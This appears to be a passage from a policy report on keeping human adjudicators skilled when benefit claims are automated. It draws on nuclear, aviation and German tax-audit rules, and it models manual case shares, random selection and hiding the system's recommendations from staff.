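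The nuclear rules may soon change. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the parts being revised, including the one on operators' licenses, which contains both the shift minimum and the annual test. According to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), the September proposal is meant to remove outdated requirements and allow more flexibility. The final rule should appear by March 31, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The figures here were in force in August 2026, and a legislator who wants to copy them should check the final rule.

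### How far the comparison holds for casework

Benefits offices differ from aviation most in the time available. A claim can wait longer than an aircraft whose autopilot has failed, so an office may be able to retrain many of its staff after an interruption begins, as long as enough people are in practice to supervise them.

Suppose an office has 320 adjudicators who are out of practice and, following the nuclear rule, requires each to work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Each adjudicator still in practice can supervise two colleagues at a time, and newly returned staff do not supervise others. With 20 people in practice, the office can bring back 40 adjudicators a week, so it needs eight weeks to bring back everyone. With 80, it needs two weeks. Forty hours may be too short for casework, and supervisors will decide fewer claims while they teach, as California found when it hired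 extra staff during the pandemic. Because recovery time depends on how many staff are in practice when the system fails, the office should know that number.

A claims office also doesn't need to keep all of its staff in practice, because it can send difficult cases to the people who can handle them. An airline has to keep all of its pilots qualified, since either pilot on a flight may have to take control. The office could apply a practice minimum to a named group, the *fallback list*, and leave other staff to supervise the automated system. This would cost less than training everybody, but the office would have to keep adding recruits to the list, or it would lose most of its skill when the current members retired.

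Simulation is cheaper for a benefits agency than for a nuclear plant. The plant needs a close copy of its control room, while the agency can remove the decision from an old file and ask an adjudicator to decide the claim again. But adjudicators can't practice interviewing with an old file. To practice questioning an employer who says a warehouse worker quit, they would need a colleague to play the employer, or a live claim.

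Licensing is harder to reproduce for benefit adjudicators. Reactor operators hold a federal license, and the plant can't waive the license conditions when it is short of staff. Benefit adjudicators generally have no personal license, so their agency would set the rule, decide who had met it and bear the inconvenience of enforcing it. Managers would be tempted to suspend practice when the backlog grew. A legislature could reduce that temptation by putting the minimum in law or by having an outside auditor check the records.

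The rules adjudicators apply can also change every year, unlike the physics of landing an airplane. If a legislature changes what counts as a good reason to quit a job, programmers update the automated system, and staff may never apply the new rule by hand. An adjudicator who decided 50 claims last year could then have practiced only the old rule. The nuclear regulations address a similar problem by requiring operators to keep up with changes to the plant's design, procedures and license. A benefits agency could likewise require staff to decide some claims unaided soon after each major amendment.

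### Sample rules for a benefits office

An agency that chose encouragement might write:

> Supervisors should give every adjudicator regular opportunities to decide claims without seeing the automated system's output. The supervisor decides when to do this, taking into account the backlog, the adjudicator's experience and any payment deadline.

A supervisor could follow this rule for years without assigning a single unaided claim, because there is nearly always a backlog. Adjudicators might not object to this if unaided claims lowered their productivity figures. The agency could make the rule harder to ignore by publishing each team's monthly count of unaided claims and excluding those claims from its speed targets, but nobody would have to act if the count was zero.

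A practice minimum could read:

> To be on the fallback list, an adjudicator must have decided at least 12 claims by unaided processing in the past 90 days, including at least four in which the worker and the employer gave conflicting accounts. An adjudicator who falls short must decide claims for 40 hours under the supervision of someone on the list before rejoining it. The office must keep at least 60 adjudicators on the list.

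The numbers are placeholders, which an agency would replace after working out how much practice it needs and can afford. The requirement for conflicting accounts keeps staff from choosing the 12 easiest claims and never practicing the skills at the top of the ranking. The 90-day period comes from the pilot rule. With calendar quarters, as in the nuclear rule, an adjudicator could finish one batch of claims in early January and start the next in late June, almost six months later. Without the last sentence, managers could avoid most of the work by putting only a few people on the list.

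Staff could still evade this rule by reading the system's recommendation before they start and recording the claim as unaided. A hurried supervisor might sign off on the 40 hours without watching much of the work. The agency would need access logs and spot checks to catch either problem.

For a test, the rule might be:

> Once a year, every adjudicator on the fallback list must decide six unfamiliar claims without the automated system, under the law in force that day. An examiner from outside the office chooses the claims and marks the decisions. An adjudicator who fails leaves the list until they retrain and pass.

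An office could coach staff the week before the test, which would raise their scores without showing how they would perform in an unexpected interruption. Giving offices short notice would help prevent this. Managers could also take weak adjudicators off the list just before the test, so the agency should publish the number removed alongside the pass rate. If the examiner reused the same files every year, staff would learn the answers.

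A benefits office should probably combine a practice minimum with a test, as the nuclear industry does. Staff would then have to practice between tests, and the tests would show whether they were practicing enough. Gan and Gan argue that counting course hours or requiring human clicks does not show that people have learned anything. They would judge such rules by whether staff can, without aid, detect errors at a stated rate until help arrives. By that standard, a minimum of 12 claims every 90 days is only a first guess.

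The office can improve the guess by comparing test scores with the number of claims each person has decided unaided. It should assign those numbers itself, because the best adjudicators may volunteer for more practice and make it look more effective than it is. In time, this could give the office the kind of evidence the FAA's advisers lacked when they warned against quotas. Until the test is ready, the office could begin with encouragement, provided it counts unaided claims from the first month.

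## Setting the share of cases

A legislature that wants to keep some casework manual may require a percentage, such as 2% of claims. A percentage is easy to write into law and audit, but it doesn't determine how many cases each adjudicator decides or how much work the agency could do if automated processing were interrupted.

### What a 2% share buys

Suppose a hypothetical agency receives 1,000,000 applications a year. An official takes two hours to decide one by hand and works 1,500 hours a year. Deciding every application by hand would take 2,000,000 hours, the work of about 1,333 full-time staff. Deciding 2% by hand would mean 20,000 cases and 40,000 hours, the work of about 27 full-time staff.

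The agency could spread those cases over 200 people. Each would decide 100 a year, about two a week, and spend 87% of their time on other work, such as supervising the automated system. If the system failed and all 200 moved to casework full time, they could each decide 750 applications a year, for a total of 150,000, or 15% of the flow.

The agency could instead give all 20,000 cases to a unit of 27 people who do nothing else. They would stay well practiced, but because they already work full time, they would still cover only 2% of cases during an interruption.

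The number of applications cancels out of this calculation:

> share of the flow that practiced staff could handle = manual share × (full-time caseload ÷ practice caseload)

For the group of 200, that is 2% × (750 ÷ 100), or 15%. If staff needed only the 12 claims every 90 days in the sample rule above, or about 49 a year, the same 2% would keep about 410 people in practice, enough to handle 31% of the flow. The formula doesn't test whether 49 cases a year is enough. With ten cases a year each, it gives 150% coverage, although few people would stay competent on so few cases.

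It also assumes that staff work as fast as they would with daily practice, and that the agency can release them from their other duties while worried claimants are calling. Even then, staff could process only 15% of the about 19,200 applications arriving each week, and about 16,300 would join a backlog.

Airlines face a similar dilution of practice. The FAA warned in a 2013 alert that some pilots may get less practice on flights with extra crew. Requiring a percentage of flights to be flown by hand would not give landing practice to a pilot who was resting during the landing.

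### Spreading the practice or concentrating it

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso et al., 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how two agencies with the same manual share and the same average skill can have very different distributions of skill among their staff. In the model, a person's skill rises toward a maximum while they work alone and falls toward a minimum while they use AI. In the long run, average skill depends only on the fraction of people using AI. People end up with similar skill if they switch often between the two, but if they rarely switch, the population can split into experts and people who depend on the AI.

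This is a problem for the plan to spread cases over 200 people. If the minimum skill is zero, a person in this model who often switches and works alone 13% of the time ends up with about 13% of full skill. Two hundred such people have no more total skill than 27 experts, and their skill is probably less useful, because several adjudicators who each know an eighth of the job can't decide a disputed claim together. Spreading the cases helps only if a person's first hundred cases a year add much more to their skill than the next hundred.

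Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, give a formula that allows for this. If a person always does a fraction *u* of their tasks unaided, their skill settles at

> *u* ÷ (*u* + Δ(1 − *u*))

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Δ at 1, skill equals *u*, as in the previous model. Suppose forgetting is weak and Δ is 0.1. Someone who does 13% of their work unaided then keeps about 60% of full skill, and spreading the cases is clearly better. If Δ is 2, the value the paper uses in most of its illustrations, that person keeps only 7%, and the agency would do better with its 27 specialists.

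Nobody has measured Δ for benefit adjudicators. Tatel found that a few chances to practice prevented most of the monthly loss of accuracy, which suggests that Δ is low, but the finding came from physical skills. An agency could estimate Δ from the same comparison of test scores and unaided claims that it would use to refine a practice minimum.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people solving logic puzzles, supports keeping these records for each person. The share of time participants spent working alone predicted how their skill changed, but how often they asked the AI for help did not. People who choose to work alone may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that working alone caused the improvement, but it suggests that an agency would learn more from each adjudicator's hours of unaided work than from how often they open the automated tool.

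The agency also has to decide who should be among the 200. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models an employer that can keep workers involved in a task at which AI outperforms them. If workers can't change jobs, the employer involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn and cost the least to bring up to a useful level. If workers can leave, the employer may do the opposite, because skilled workers are attracted to jobs that build their skills further. The model assumes employers can't compete on pay, which is often true of government offices with fixed salary scales.

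Involvement in the model is broader than unaided processing because it includes reviewing the AI's output. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with a fallback list of only veterans. Such a list would be quick to set up, but the agency would gain little new skill from the cases it gave them. If the list had only recruits, nobody on it could teach them.

### Holding enough skill until help arrives

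When a system fails, the agency can start retraining people that day, but until the training takes effect it has only its reserve. Gan and Gan give a rule for how large the reserve must be:

> skill at the start ≥ required skill ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1)

Here *q* is the fraction of skill that survives each period, and *L* is the number of periods before new training counts. In their example, the organization needs a skill level of 1, keeps 90% of its skill from one period to the next, and waits four periods for new training to count. If it starts with 1, it falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, and misses its standard in three of the four periods. If it starts with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372, it falls to 1.235, then 1.111, and reaches 1 in the last period before the training takes effect. The exponent is *L* − 1 because the first period uses the starting skill before any has faded.

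A long wait raises the requirement quickly. At the same rate of loss, an organization facing a wait of eight periods would need to start with about 2.09, more than twice the standard. Training already under way lowers the requirement. If recruits with a combined skill of 0.2 were due one period after the failure, the organization in the example could start with about 1.15 instead of 1.372.

The rule assumes that working by hand during the interruption has no effect on skill. That is probably too pessimistic for a benefits office, where adjudicators would decide claims all day and should improve with practice. The rule suits staff departures better. Gan and Gan treat departures as part of the loss, and the same arithmetic works for a head count. If the agency needs 200 practiced adjudicators throughout an interruption, 5% of them leave each quarter, and a replacement takes a year to train,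 it should begin with 200 ÷ 0.95³, or about 234.

Gan and Gan recommend setting *L* to the time trainees take to become competent. This is a cautious choice, since trainees can do some useful work before then. Using the length of the official course would not be cautious enough.

The rule gives an amount of skill, which the agency must then convert into a number of cases. To hold a reserve of 1.372 while losing 10% each period, the agency must add about 0.137 through practice and training in every period before the interruption. It can find out how many unaided cases that takes only by testing its own staff.

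### A model that appears to recommend 20%

An official looking for a ready-made percentage may come across Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, a paper that reports results for specific amounts of mandatory practice. Its model has two equations. The first describes a person's skill, *H*, which runs from 0 to 1:

> d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

*D* is the fraction of work the person delegates to AI. The first part of the equation is learning, which is proportional to the work the person still does, 1 − *D*. Learning is slow for beginners, who have little to build on, and for people close to mastery. The small number ε lets someone with no skill begin to learn. The second part is forgetting, which is faster the more skill the person has and the more they delegate. α and β are the speeds of learning and forgetting.

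The second equation describes how delegation changes:

> d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

*K* is the AI's ability on the same scale as *H*, and *D̄* is the average delegation among everyone in the model. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate more. γ and δ set the strength of these two influences. Delegation can become a trap, because a person who delegates loses skill, which widens the AI's lead and leads the person to delegate more.

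Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with *K* at 0.9 and starting skill of about 0.8. Even without a practice rule, the AI was unavailable in 5% of steps, which gave everyone a little practice.

| Mandatory practice | Skill at the end | Gain over the row above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.159 | |
| 10% | 0.218 | 0.059 |
| 20% | 0.305 | 0.087 |
| 30% | 0.418 | 0.113 |
| 40% | 0.528 | 0.110 |

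With 20% practice, skill is 0.305. The paper emphasizes that this is 92% higher than with no practice rule, but it is still less than a third of full skill, and these people had lost more than 60% of the skill they started with. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that 20% practice preserves "the majority of human capability". Only 40% practice keeps skill above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience.

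These percentages are also shares of each person's work rather than of the agency's cases. Everyone in the simulation practices, as if each week had one day without AI. In the hypothetical agency, a 2% manual share spread over 200 people takes up 13% of each person's time, so the row for 10% practice is the nearest comparison. The table therefore does not show that the agency needs to process at least a tenth of its cases by hand. The paper did not test any amount of practice below 10%.

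There are deeper reasons not to use the table as advice. A time step has no fixed length, and nobody knows what error rate in benefit decisions would correspond to a skill of 0.305. The paper estimates forgetting rates from real studies, but it bases each estimate on a single measurement. For colonoscopy, it calculates that a constant rate of decline of 0.02 a week would produce the 21% fall in detection after 12 weeks with AI. A rate can be calculated this way for any fall over any period, so the calculation can't test the equation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this method leaves zero degrees of freedom.

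The rate for pilots has an even weaker basis, because it treats the 38% of pilots who failed a simulator task as a 38% loss of skill, which assumes that nearly all of them could once have passed. The estimated rates range from 0.002 a month for pilots to 0.047 a session for students. The supplement's baseline for the simulations, 0.03 a step, is not one of these estimates.

The best evidence for the model comes from school mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. When internet use is the measure of delegation, the first equation fits 102 scores closely with only three adjustable parameters. But using the internet is very different from having software decide benefit claims, and Park and colleagues accept that the fit can't establish a cause.

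In the simulations, skill collapses once the AI's ability passes about 0.85. Park and colleagues call this threshold a hypothesis derived from the model and write that current evidence does not support the model's structural predictions. The claim that a population can become trapped in dependence assumes the same untested structure.

The paper also misdescribes its aviation precedent. It describes the FAA's 2013 and 2017 alerts as "effectively implementing a mandatory practice policy", but the FAA only encouraged manual flying in both alerts and warned against quotas in the second.

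Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calculates a much larger share. In this model, people must stay involved in 92% of radiology work and 75% of software development to keep their skill constant. The figures are so high because Bauer assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. Radiology needs the larger share because its AI fails less often, in 10% of cases compared with 30% for software. The calculation no longer applies if staff also learn from ordinary cases they decide themselves, as a manual share is meant to let them do. The percentage an agency takes from a published model could therefore vary widely, depending on how the modeler assumes people learn.

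### Whether lost skill can come back

The case for processing a share of cases by hand is much stronger if the loss of skill is permanent. Park and colleagues argue that it nearly is, and that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it, but their equations don't support this. The paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 time units in one place, and its supplement gives about 2,000 units to get from no skill to half of full skill.

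With the supplement's values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) and no delegation, the first equation gives about 92 steps for a person to go from zero to half of full skill. The figure of 2,000 is how long a person would take to reach full skill if they kept learning at the initial, slowest speed, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Recovery in this model is slow, but a nearly complete loss of skill, from 0.8 to 0.05, also takes about 92 steps for a person who delegates everything and forgets at the baseline rate.

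In the two rival models, the danger comes from people's choices about when to use AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who delegates a fixed share of tasks ends up at the same skill level whatever skill they started with. The trap appears only when people delegate more because the AI is outperforming them. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, anyone who goes back to working alone regains skill, but the population may not go back. In one example, people switch to AI en masse when its benefit rises to 0.925 and don't return until it falls to 0.325.

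An agency could fall into a similar cycle. If unaided decisions got worse each year, managers would have good reason to send fewer cases to staff, who would then get even less practice. A manual share fixed in law would break that cycle because managers couldn't reduce it when results fell. But if the share were too small, staff skill could stay low indefinitely.

The most obvious way for an agency to lose casework skill for good is to have nobody left who can teach it, and none of these models includes this. The closest they come is Park and colleagues' parameter ε, which they interpret as training programs, documentation and apprenticeships. When they raise it from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery takes 28 time units instead of 77.8. The values are arbitrary, but it is plausible that an up-to-date procedures manual and a few good trainers would shorten an agency's recovery considerably, and they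 would cost little compared with processing a large share of cases by hand.

### Calculating a share

No published percentage is reliable, so an agency should set the share by working backward from what it would need during an interruption. The hypothetical agency could do this in five steps.

1. Decide how much of the flow staff must handle from the first day. Some claims can wait, and the agency might be able to continue existing payments for a few weeks without a new decision. Suppose the claims that can't wait are 15% of the total, or 150,000 a year.
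2. Divide by what one person can decide working full time. At 750 cases a year, the agency needs 200 people.
3. Add enough people to cover departures until replacements are ready. With 5% leaving each quarter and a year of training, the agency needs 234.
4. Choose how many unaided cases each person needs to stay competent. The agency might start with 100 a year and adjust the number after testing staff.
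5. Multiply the people by the cases. That gives 23,400 cases a year, a manual share of about 2.3% and the work of about 31 full-time staff.

The first and fourth steps depend most on judgment, so the agency should check how different assumptions in those steps change the answer. The table holds the other assumptions constant.

| Share of flow to cover | People in practice | Manual share at 50 cases each | At 100 cases each | At 200 cases each |
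|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 234 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 467 | 2.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 778 | 3.9% | 7.8% | 15.6% |

A 2.3% share appears twice, once for 234 people with 100 cases each and once for 467 people with 50. The second group could handle twice as much work in an interruption, provided that 50 cases a year is enough. But the agency would need 467 employees who could leave their usual duties, and it might not have that many if it had automated most of its work.

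The time needed to retrain staff can change the answer more than any other figure. If the agency still employs several hundred former adjudicators who could return after a week of supervised work, it can plan for a small practiced group on the first day and expand quickly. That group must be large enough to handle the claims that can't wait a few weeks and to supervise the returning adjudicators. If the former adjudicators have left, the agency has to train recruits, and it should plan for the practiced group to handle the work alone for a year or more.

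A law based on this calculation should specify the minimum number of staff to keep in practice and the minimum number of cases for each. The agency can then calculate the percentage from those two numbers and the year's applications. If the law specified only the percentage, the agency could comply by assigning the manual cases to a unit of about 30 specialists, and everyone would get less practice when applications fell. In a recession, applications might double, and a fixed percentage would then require twice as many manual cases when staff had the least time for them.

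The agency should make the first calculation before it reduces its staff. At that point it can start with a generous number of cases per person, say 200, and lower that number each year as long as test results do not decline. If it starts with too few cases, it may not discover the mistake until the people who could have corrected it have retired.

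## Selecting the cases and making sure they are really worked by hand

The calculation gave the hypothetical agency 23,400 manual cases a year for 234 people, but did not determine which applications to use. If supervisors choose them, they will probably hand out the quickest claims when the office is busy. Even well-chosen cases achieve little if officials rush through them, as has happened in Germany, where the law requires tax offices to examine some randomly chosen returns in full.

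### Random selection, and an accidental alternative

In a simple lottery, software gives every application the same chance of selection when it arrives, before the automated system assesses it. Supervisors then can't keep the hard claims away from staff, and the selected cases resemble the rest, so the agency can fairly compare manual decisions with automated ones. The software should also assign the cases to staff at random. If the best adjudicators got the hardest claims, their error rates would make them look less skilled than they are.

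A fixed time slot, such as Friday afternoons without automated help, would be easier to run. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States that ended up with a similar rule by accident. In December 2021, its child protection office introduced a score from 1 to 20, based on a prediction of whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers met for an hour at a time to decide which reports of abuse or neglect needed a response. Because of a technical limitation, the supervisor could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

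Once the score was available, morning teams sent 48% of cases for investigation or assessment and afternoon teams sent 37%, though the average score was 11 in both. In Haim and Vaithianathan's regressions, which cover a smaller set of cases, using the tool slightly reduced the rate, mainly for lower-risk children, and the overall effect was largely not statistically significant. The gap between the teams therefore may not mean that seeing the score made staff more willing to act.

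Afternoon teams saw slightly more children with very high scores than morning teams did, and on quieter days they could also receive reports that the morning teams had not had time to discuss. The researchers could not check whether the gap between the sessions existed before the score was introduced, because unreliable timestamps prevented them from sorting the earlier cases into morning and afternoon. The study's abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how the two groups changed, but the timestamps ruled this out, according to its limitations section. Assigning cases by lottery would have given the county a much clearer answer.

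The effects of the score were small and faded with time, so the afternoon teams apparently lost little by working without it. This is only mildly encouraging, because these people had always made such decisions unaided before the score was introduced, and the data end less than two years afterwards. The study also compares decisions and does not measure skill.

### How many hard cases to include

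Suppose 10% of the agency's million applications involve conflicting accounts. A simple lottery would give each of the 234 people about ten of these a year. The sample practice minimum is four every 90 days, or about 16 a year, so most people would fall short.

The agency could instead use a *stratified* draw, in which it sorts applications into groups and holds a separate lottery for each. To make a third of the manual cases disputed, as in the sample rule, it would draw 7,800 of the 100,000 disputed claims and 15,600 of the 900,000 ordinary ones. Each person would then decide about 33 disputed claims and 67 ordinary ones a year. Recruits would need a smaller share of disputed claims at first.

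Hard cases take longer. If an ordinary claim takes 1.5 hours and a disputed one takes 6.5, the average over all applications is still the two hours assumed earlier, but the manual cases would require the work of 49 full-time staff instead of 31. An agency that could not afford this might settle for 16 disputed claims per person, which would require about 36 staff.

Over-sampling also distorts the statistics. Suppose staff and the system disagree on 20% of disputed claims and 2% of ordinary ones. They would disagree on 8% of the cases in the stratified sample, but on only 3.8% of all applications. The agency has to weight each group by its share of all applications before it publishes an error rate.

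The groups should depend on facts about the application, such as whether the employer contests it, not on the system's decision or confidence. Canada's visitor visa program illustrates the problem. Software has sorted applications from China and India since 2018, according to *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada. In simple cases, the software can find the applicant eligible, and an officer then checks for security concerns and criminal records. The department redirects "a certain percentage" of these files for full human review to make sure the system is fair and works as intended.

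People often have this kind of arrangement in mind when they propose a random manual sample, but IRCC does not describe the selection as random or give the percentage. The files all come from applications that the software has already classified as simple and eligible. Checking them can reveal wrongful approvals, but it gives officers little practice with difficult applications. An officer who knows where a file came from also knows what the system decided.

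### Hiding the system's answer

Before staff work a case by hand, the agency has to remove the system's recommendation from the file, along with traces of it such as a prefilled payment amount, a risk flag or a draft notice. Staff can still use ordinary tools like the wage database, as long as these would still be available if the automated system were interrupted. If the database runs on the same platform as the automated system, staff should sometimes practice without the database.

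The system can still assess the application in the background. The agency would hide the system's answer until the official had recorded a decision with reasons, and then show both. Without this comparison, an adjudicator could make the same mistake repeatedly and never learn of it. The system can also be wrong, so when the two answers differ, somebody has to find out which is right. Otherwise staff will learn to imitate the system's errors.

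Some staff will look for help elsewhere, perhaps by pasting the file into a general-purpose chatbot. Access logs will show some of this. Supervisors can also ask an adjudicator to explain a recent decision without the file, which is difficult for someone who copied the decision.

Hiding the system's answer can't undo what staff have already learned from it. Haim and Vaithianathan think it unlikely that the county's screeners had learned to rate risk as the tool did over a short period. It is much more likely after ten years of supervising an automated system. An adjudicator who agrees with the system on 98% of claims may be skilled, or may just know what it usually decides.

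### Whose decision counts

In the arrangement described so far, the applicant receives the official's decision. The alternative is *double processing*, in which the system decides the claim and pays it at once, and an official works through a copy of the original file for practice. Strictly speaking, such cases are not part of the manual share, because staff do not decide them. A law that requires a manual share should specify whether practice cases count toward it, because otherwise an agency could meet the whole requirement with them.

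Double processing protects applicants because nobody waits longer and a rusty adjudicator can't wrongly deny anyone money. It therefore suits recruits, officials returning after a long absence, and claims too urgent for a slower process. Its main drawback, as with old files, is that officials can't practice questioning people. The warehouse worker and the employer have already answered questions, and calling them again about a settled claim would annoy and possibly alarm them. Officials would also know that their decision would not affect the claim, which may tempt them to hurry.

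With live decisions, staff have to do the questioning themselves, and the agency needs a rule for when the official and the system disagree. If the official's answer always stands, applicants are harmed by any mistakes made for the sake of practice. If the system's answer always stands, the agency processes each claim twice and delays the decision. A better rule is to issue the decision immediately when the two agree and otherwise send the claim to a second official, who sees both answers without knowing which came from the system. In the stratified example, the second official would receive about 1,870 claims a year, most of them disputed. Reworking each from the beginning would require about seven more full-time staff. Fewer could be enough if the second official examined only the point of disagreement.

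Double processing also produces disagreements, which the agency has to act on. If an official concludes that the system wrongly denied a claim, someone has to reopen it. An agency that lacks the staff to do so will be tempted not to compare the official's decisions with the system's at all.

It is probably sensible for experienced adjudicators to handle disputed claims, where fact-finding matters most, as live cases and to use a mix of live and practice files for the rest.

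### Protecting the people selected

If an automated decision takes a day and a manual one takes three weeks, the lottery makes thousands of people wait longer for money. The agency can reduce the wait by putting manual cases at the front of the queue, since they are a small share of the total. It can also set a deadline, after which it releases the sealed answer and a supervisor finishes the case. Staff short of time might let the deadline pass to get the answer, so a case that ends this way should not count toward anyone's practice minimum.

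People in urgent need should not be in the live lottery. The agency can use double processing for their claims instead, so that staff still see such cases and the agency still learns whether the system handles them correctly.

Unequal treatment is harder to prevent than delay. An official might ask for documents that the system would not have requested, and some applicants will lose a benefit because they fail to reply. An official might also be more generous than the system, which is unfair to applicants who were not selected, even though the lottery gave everyone an equal chance. The agency should therefore hold staff and the system to the same legal standard and the same list of required documents, and regularly compare their approval rates and waiting times. Because selection is random within each group, a persistent gap between similar claims handled by staff and by the system would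 mean that the two were applying the law differently.

Over-sampling needs its own justification because, in the example, a disputed claim is 4.5 times as likely as an ordinary one to go to an official. Bavaria's state audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, raised a related objection in its *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022) to a tax scheme in which officials assign taxpayers to risk classes and those in the lowest class face a less strict automated filter. It argued that the scheme builds in unequal treatment based on officials' inconsistent personal forecasts. The finance ministry denied that the filters endangered equal taxation. A benefits agency could defend over-sampling more easily if it published its groups and selection rates and let no individual official place an applicant in a group.

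Some applicants will ask for a human decision, and others will ask to avoid one. The agency can grant these requests, but it should record them separately, because applicants who make them probably differ from those who don't.

### Germany's random tax checks

German tax offices run income tax returns through a filter that checks for signs of lost revenue, such as a new type of income or a large change from the previous year. If it finds none, the office can issue the tax notice without an official reading the return. Otherwise the filter generates prompts, and officials are generally supposed to deal only with those. Since a 2016 reform, section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code has allowed such filters only if enough cases are also selected at random for officials to examine in full.

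Rhineland-Palatinate makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year. It set its random share at 3%, then cut it to 2%, the level in other states, from the 2018 tax year. That is still at least 26,000 assessments a year. The state tax office told its staff that the random cases serve quality assurance and prevention, which are unrelated to preserving officials' skill.

The state's Court of Audit (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz) tested whether the full examinations were taking place. Its *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) covers 488 randomly selected assessments at four local offices. The auditors found defects in 293 of them, or 60%. A defect could be a legal error that affected or could have affected the tax, or a failure to clarify the facts. The offices had set taxes a net €175,000 too low and not adequately checked income and deductions worth almost €2.1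 million.

Taxpayers no longer send in most of their receipts, so an official who examines a case fully should often need to ask for some. Officials took a fact-finding step in only one case in five. When the figures looked doubtful, they omitted even simple checks, such as looking up the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace. The auditors saw no difference in scope or depth between the random cases and ordinary ones in which officials only had to deal with individual prompts.

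It was hard to reconstruct from the files what had happened, because in almost 40% of the cases the auditors examined, the office had not correctly recorded the taxpayer's original figures, and officials had not marked their own changes. The tax office based its analyses mainly on the average extra tax from the random cases. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz considered this average uninformative because it did not show why officials had changed an assessment. These shortcomings also mattered outside the state, since national working groups use data from the random cases to adjust the filter.

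The tax office replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them in the new approach. It had since told them to examine random cases comprehensively and without private thresholds for amounts too small to bother with. As evidence of improvement, it pointed out that officials were now changing taxpayers' figures more often. The auditors still wanted written instructions, because the national guidance called only for a "deeper" examination. They proposed five points:

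- Officials examine the whole case.
- They do not ignore items below a certain amount.
- They do not accept a figure merely because it is credible and plausible.
- They request the documents they need.
- They record their work and legal reasoning so that someone else can follow it.

The tax office agreed to review its instructions. It rejected a proposal for section heads to sign off on random cases because the federal government and the states were developing a different national approval scheme.

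Auditors elsewhere found similar problems. In Bavaria, the tax administration's own inspectors criticized the handling of 34% of 349 random cases between 2018 and 2020. In a separate audit of deductions for supporting relatives, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof found fault with 16 of 20 cases. It concluded that attempts to improve the work by raising officials' awareness had failed. The Rechnungshof von Berlin's *Jahresbericht 2019* (2019) has a chapter on the "considerable deficits" in how the city's tax offices handled the system. The auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate wrote that their findings matched those from Bavaria and Berlin.

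Later reports give little sign of improvement. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Besteuerung von Einkünften aus Vermietung und Verpachtung* (2024) examines rental income for the 2020 tax year and includes 135 random cases. The table compares them with similar cases from an audit published in 2007/2008. The administration had selected those earlier cases for intensive examination.

| Item on the return | Documented, 2007/2008 audit | Documented, 2024 audit |
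|---|---:|---:|
| Financing costs | 79.9% | 23.7% |
| Maintenance costs | 64.3% | 11.8% |

The comparison overstates the decline. Since the 2017 tax year, taxpayers have had to submit receipts only when a form requires them or the tax office requests them, and officials need not request every receipt in a random case. The tax office argued that a case without receipts was not necessarily badly handled. Even so, Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz concluded that more than 15 years of guidance and training had not fixed the problem, and called for binding rules on when to request evidence, at least for newly declared rental income.

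Bavaria's auditors had recommended dedicated quality-assurance teams. Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) reports that the finance ministry rejected the teams in November 2022, saying that no evidence from other states showed they worked. The auditors replied that there could hardly be any such evidence, since only North Rhine-Westphalia had these teams. After the state parliament asked for concrete measures, the ministry reported in November 2024 that it had covered the subject at a conference and in training courses. By June 2025 the auditors considered their concerns largely met, although they gave no new error rate and the measures closely resemble the awareness-raising they had earlier judged a failure.

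### Lost skill, workload or missing instructions

The 60% figure does not prove that German officials have lost the ability to examine a tax return, because the audits recorded what officials did and did not test what they could do. Several findings also point to other causes. An official who attempted a full examination and did it badly would usually have asked the taxpayer for something, but in four out of five cases the official asked for nothing. Checking the distance to someone's workplace requires no rare skill. Most of the work had also not disappeared. *Struktur der Steuerverwaltung* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2019) puts the share of income tax returns that the state processed almost entirely automatically at less than 7% for 2016. It also mentions error rates of up to 50% in earlier audits, so poor work was not confined to the random cases.

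Some loss of skill is still possible. Officials who answer prompts all day do not practice examining a whole return. In 91 of the 132 legal errors found in the 2024 audit, officials had accepted rents net of service charges, although the law requires gross figures. The filter had no prompt for this when the taxpayer left out the charges altogether. Officials may have forgotten the rule, or they may have stopped looking for anything the filter did not flag. Bavaria's auditors suspected that few officials still knew individual taxpayers' affairs as a whole, because of staff turnover, redrawn districts and the practice of checking only selected points. That is a loss of knowledge about particular cases, though, not necessarily of general ability.

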